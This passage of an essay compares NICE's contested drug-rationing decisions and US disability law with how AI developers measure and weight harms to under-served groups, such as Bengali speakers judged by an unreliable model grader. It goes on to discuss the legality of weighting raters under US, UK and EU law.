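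The distinction between research and use is sensible, but HHS refused to list acceptable methods. An agency that wants to compare drugs carefully therefore takes a legal risk that an agency negotiating without a published method may avoid. Yet the second agency's decisions could be just as unfair and much harder to challenge.

At least this part of the rule has survived a lawsuit. In 2024, Texas and 16 other states asked a federal court to strike down the whole rule. They also argued that section 504, the disability law behind the rule, was unconstitutional, but later dropped that claim, as Disability Scoop's *States Decline To Drop Lawsuit Threatening Disability Rights Protections* reports. By September 2026, the federal government and the five states still suing had agreed to settle the case, then called *Texas v. Kennedy*.

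The *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) lists the provisions the parties asked the judge to remove. All concern the duty to serve disabled people in the "most integrated setting", which broadly means in the community rather than an institution when appropriate. The section on value assessment is not among them. The judge approved the settlement on 23 September. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026) confirms that the rest of the 2024 rule is unaffected. The removal applies in every state, according to the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD, 2026).

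The limit on discounting added years therefore still stands, but it isn't secure. The judge dismissed the states' remaining claims without prejudice, so the states can bring them again. NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had also declined to defend the federal government's rules on integration. Disabled patients can't count on the department to defend the value-assessment section, though it might do so more willingly.

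### A memory test that misread some patients

The discrimination complaint in the Eisai case was about the test NICE used to select patients, not the value of anyone's life. NICE had restricted donepezil to people with moderate Alzheimer's disease because the drug looked like better value for them. It estimated a cost of about £54,000 per QALY for mild and moderate patients together, and £31,000 to £38,000 for moderate patients alone. NICE defined moderate disease as a score of 10 to 20 out of 30 on the Mini Mental State Examination, a test of memory and reasoning.

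Dementia can cause a low score, but so can a learning disability, a speech problem or taking the test in a second language. Suppose a woman with moderate dementia would score 14 in Punjabi but scores 8 in English. Her English score puts her in the severe range, so she doesn't qualify for a drug that a fluent English speaker with equally advanced dementia would get.

NICE had already warned in its 2001 guidance that the scores were hard to rely on for people whose first language wasn't English, and several experts raised the point again in 2006. At the appeal hearing, the committee's chairman, Andrew Stevens, acknowledged the problem but didn't want to fill the guidance with exceptions. He thought doctors could use common sense. The appeal panel agreed that the guidance would not have a significant discriminatory effect if doctors applied it responsibly.

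In *Eisai Ltd. v The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, the High Court judge, Dobbs (2007), ruled that this was "not good enough". As a public authority, NICE had a duty to consider the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equal opportunities. The panel's listed members included a barrister, but nobody at the hearing had discussed that duty. NICE had asked what doctors could do about the risk, but it should also have asked what it could do itself.

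Stevens's argument about length was weak, too. On the same day as the drug guidance, NICE had published a broader guideline on dementia care that dealt with the exceptions in four short points. It told doctors not to rely on the score for groups including people with learning disabilities and people not fluent in the language of the test. But only the drug guidance obliged the NHS to pay, so a patient covered by these exceptions in the guideline could still have trouble getting funding.

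Dobbs didn't accept every claim of unfairness. The companies and the Alzheimer's Society also argued that very intelligent people could score above 20 while moderately ill. She was not persuaded that they needed an exception, because nobody had defined "high IQ" and the trials already covered people with a range of abilities. She also didn't decide whether NICE should fund donepezil for mild disease. NICE then amended the guidance to tell doctors when not to rely on the score.

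### When a committee has considered the people who lose

NICE did much better in a similar case two years later. It had recommended alendronate, a cheap drug that prevents fractures in women with osteoporosis, or thinning bones. Patients have to take it on an empty stomach and then stay upright for at least half an hour, which some disabled women can't do. The alternatives cost five to six times as much. One of them, Servier's strontium ranelate, cost about £90,000 per QALY for women aged 65 to 69 with one additional risk factor.

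In December 2007, four months after the Eisai ruling, NICE's appeal panel noticed that the guidance offered nothing to disabled women who couldn't take alendronate, a point none of the companies had raised. The committee reconsidered and recommended strontium ranelate for women who couldn't take the cheaper drugs, but only if their fracture risk was higher than the level at which other women could get alendronate. Some disabled women therefore had to wait until their bones were thinner before they could get any preventive drug on the NHS.

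Servier argued that this was disability discrimination, comparing a disabled woman who couldn't sit upright to take alendronate, the cheap drug, with a woman who could. In *Servier Laboratories Ltd, R (on the application of) v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, the judge, Holman (2009), disagreed. He reasoned that NICE had restricted Servier's drug because of its cost, and would treat a woman who couldn't take alendronate because of an allergy the same way.

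Whether there is any unequal treatment to explain depends on who is compared with whom. Under Holman's comparison, a rule looks neutral as soon as it also excludes a few other people for a different reason. Parliament has since changed the law through the Equality Act 2010, so a person treated unfavourably because of something arising from a disability no longer has to find a comparable person who was treated better. If the organisation knew or should have known about the disability, it must justify the treatment.

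NICE might still win today, because Holman also found its decision justified. NICE had considered the disabled women specifically, the extra cost was substantial, and paying it would have taken treatment from other patients. The duty to consider equality didn't require NICE to achieve a particular result.

One part of Holman's reasoning is less convincing. NICE had suggested that nurses could visit disabled women to help them take alendronate. Servier's barrister argued that the visits would cost more than prescribing the other drug, and Holman called this irrelevant. But a body that refuses a drug because of its cost ought to check whether its own alternative is cheaper.

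Holman said he had "neither the right, nor still less the expertise" to review the substance of NICE's decisions. Servier also complained that NICE had refused to use a favourable analysis of a subgroup of patients in a trial, but Holman left it to NICE to decide how much that evidence was worth. The company won only on its complaint that NICE had not disclosed its economic model.

An English court is therefore very unlikely to rule that a severity weight should be 1.5 instead of 1.7. It is more likely to intervene if the body that set the weight never considered the people whom the weight affects differently. This gives public bodies a strong reason to examine such effects, but it can also favor bodies that document their decisions well. Some of the disabled women in the Servier case still had no preventive drug after the committee had thought carefully about them.

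### Scores that are least accurate for the people they should protect

AI developers rely on scores much as NICE relied on the memory test, and the scores can go wrong in the same way. In the medicines example, a model makes 60 harmful mistakes per thousand answers in Bengali and 10 in English. The developer can't check every answer by hand, so it uses another model as a judge. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the mistakes in English but only 40% in Bengali, because its training included far less Bengali text. It will report 9 mistakes per thousand in English and 24 in Bengali.

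If the developer had promised to hire more raters for any language with over 30 mistakes per thousand, Bengali speakers would get none. Multiplying the Bengali figure by 1.2 would raise it only to 29. A multiplier of 1.7 would raise it to 41, but would also qualify a language with an accurate judge and 18 mistakes per thousand. The developer can't use the weight to distinguish a badly served group from one with an unreliable score.

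Training on the judge's scores could make the problem harder to see. Of the 60 Bengali mistakes per thousand, the judge detects 24 and misses 36. If training halves the detected mistakes and leaves the others unchanged, the reported rate falls by 50%, from 24 to 12 per thousand, while the true rate falls by 20%, from 60 to 48. The developer would think it had delivered twice what it promised Bengali speakers.

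Asking users whether they are satisfied has a similar weakness, because it gives the developer the least reliable information about the people it most needs to hear from. Someone with a learning disability may be pleased with a simple answer and not realise that it left out a warning. A person who struggles with English may not fill in an English feedback form.

The remedy is to test the score separately for each group. Bengali-speaking pharmacists could check a sample of answers, including some the judge had passed, because checking only flagged answers would not show which mistakes it had missed. They would find about 37 harmful mistakes in every 1,000 passed answers. The developer could then estimate that the judge catches 40% of all harmful mistakes and correct the reported figure from 24 to 60.

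If the developer can't make such a correction, it should say for which users the score is invalid and what it will use instead. Passing the problem on to the hospital or business that deploys the model would repeat NICE's mistake. These customers know even less than the developer about how the judge behaves in Bengali, just as a busy doctor knew less than NICE about the limits of the memory test.

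The duty that NICE broke applies to public authorities and others carrying out public functions, so it does not directly bind most AI developers, but it often binds their customers. An NHS hospital that uses a chatbot to advise patients has to consider how the chatbot affects people with limited English, and the hospital can ask the developer for evidence of this before signing a contract.

HHS likewise interprets section 504 as covering the algorithms and AI systems used by organisations it funds. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it found that formulas for rationing intensive care excluded people with certain disabilities or relied on their long-term chances of survival, and it worked with several states to change them.

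### Favouring a group on purpose

If the corrected score shows that Bengali speakers are badly served, the developer may want to give their judgements extra weight. Someone outside the group could then bring a complaint. No court appears to have decided whether weighting raters in preference training is lawful, so the developer has to reason from laws written for other purposes.

The closest US measure is an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Under it, federal agencies should buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on writing these requirements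 into contracts.

The order binds federal agencies, and developers have duties under it only through their contracts with those agencies. Extra weight for Bengali speakers on questions about drug doses should be fairly easy to defend, because it makes the answers more accurate. Extra weight for one ethnic group on questions about abortion or policing would be much harder to defend, because its purpose would be to change which opinion the model's answers support. Publishing the weight would help in either case, because the order is more lenient about judgements that users can find out about.

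Recruiting raters raises a separate problem. Section 1981, a federal civil rights law from 1866, bars racial discrimination in making contracts, including by private companies. If a developer turned away a white applicant to hire a Black one, the rejected applicant could have a claim even if the resulting model was fairer. Hiring people because they can read Bengali is safer, since the work requires it. Paying every rater the same and weighting their answers afterwards avoids denying anyone a contract, but it is untested whether users could then object.

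Colorado's 2024 AI act was more permissive about favouring groups. In its original form, it required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. It made an exception for using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The act would rarely have covered a chatbot's ordinary answers, which don't decide who gets a job or a home.

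The state's lawmakers postponed the act in 2025, so a developer would need to check which version, if any, now applies. That December, another executive order criticised the act on the grounds that it might force models to give false results, and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

Britain's Equality Act covers private companies that provide services to the public. Treating someone less favourably because of their race is direct discrimination, which a company generally can't justify by its good purpose. If a model guessed each user's ethnicity and gave some groups better answers, that would probably be direct discrimination. A rater weight is different because everyone gets the same model. The closest complaint would be indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A company can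 defend such a rule if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

The Act also allows positive action, meaning proportionate steps to help a group that shares a protected characteristic and is disadvantaged or underrepresented, or has different needs. Language and poverty are not themselves protected characteristics, although language is often closely linked to ethnic origin. A developer therefore has more freedom to favour people in poor neighbourhoods than to favour people of a particular race.

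EU law on racial equality also covers private services, and it lets member states keep or adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. But in employment cases in the 1990s, the EU's highest court rejected a rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men, while accepting one that allowed exceptions for individual candidates. A fixed multiplier for raters looks more like the automatic rule, but it doesn't take a job from anyone, so the comparison may be weak.

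Data protection law in Europe also restricts how developers can use information about a person's ethnicity, health or religion. Raters can give explicit consent, which is another reason to apply a weight in training rather than when people use the model. Under strict conditions, the EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but a general chatbot giving its default answers won't usually count as a high-risk system.

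Extra weight for disabled people is the easiest to defend under discrimination law. The law that applied to NICE in the Servier case required public authorities to take account of disabled people's needs "even where that involves treating disabled persons more favourably". The Equality Act now provides that treating disabled people better is not discrimination against people without a disability, and American law similarly gives people no claim for being disadvantaged because they are not disabled. A developer that gave extra weight to raters with learning disabilities would therefore take much less legal risk than one that weighted raters by race.

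For other groups in Britain and the EU, the legality of a weight may depend largely on whether the developer could have helped them with less harm to everyone else. For example, if paying for more Bengali comparisons would have avoided the extra mistakes in English, the developer would struggle to show that the weight was proportionate.
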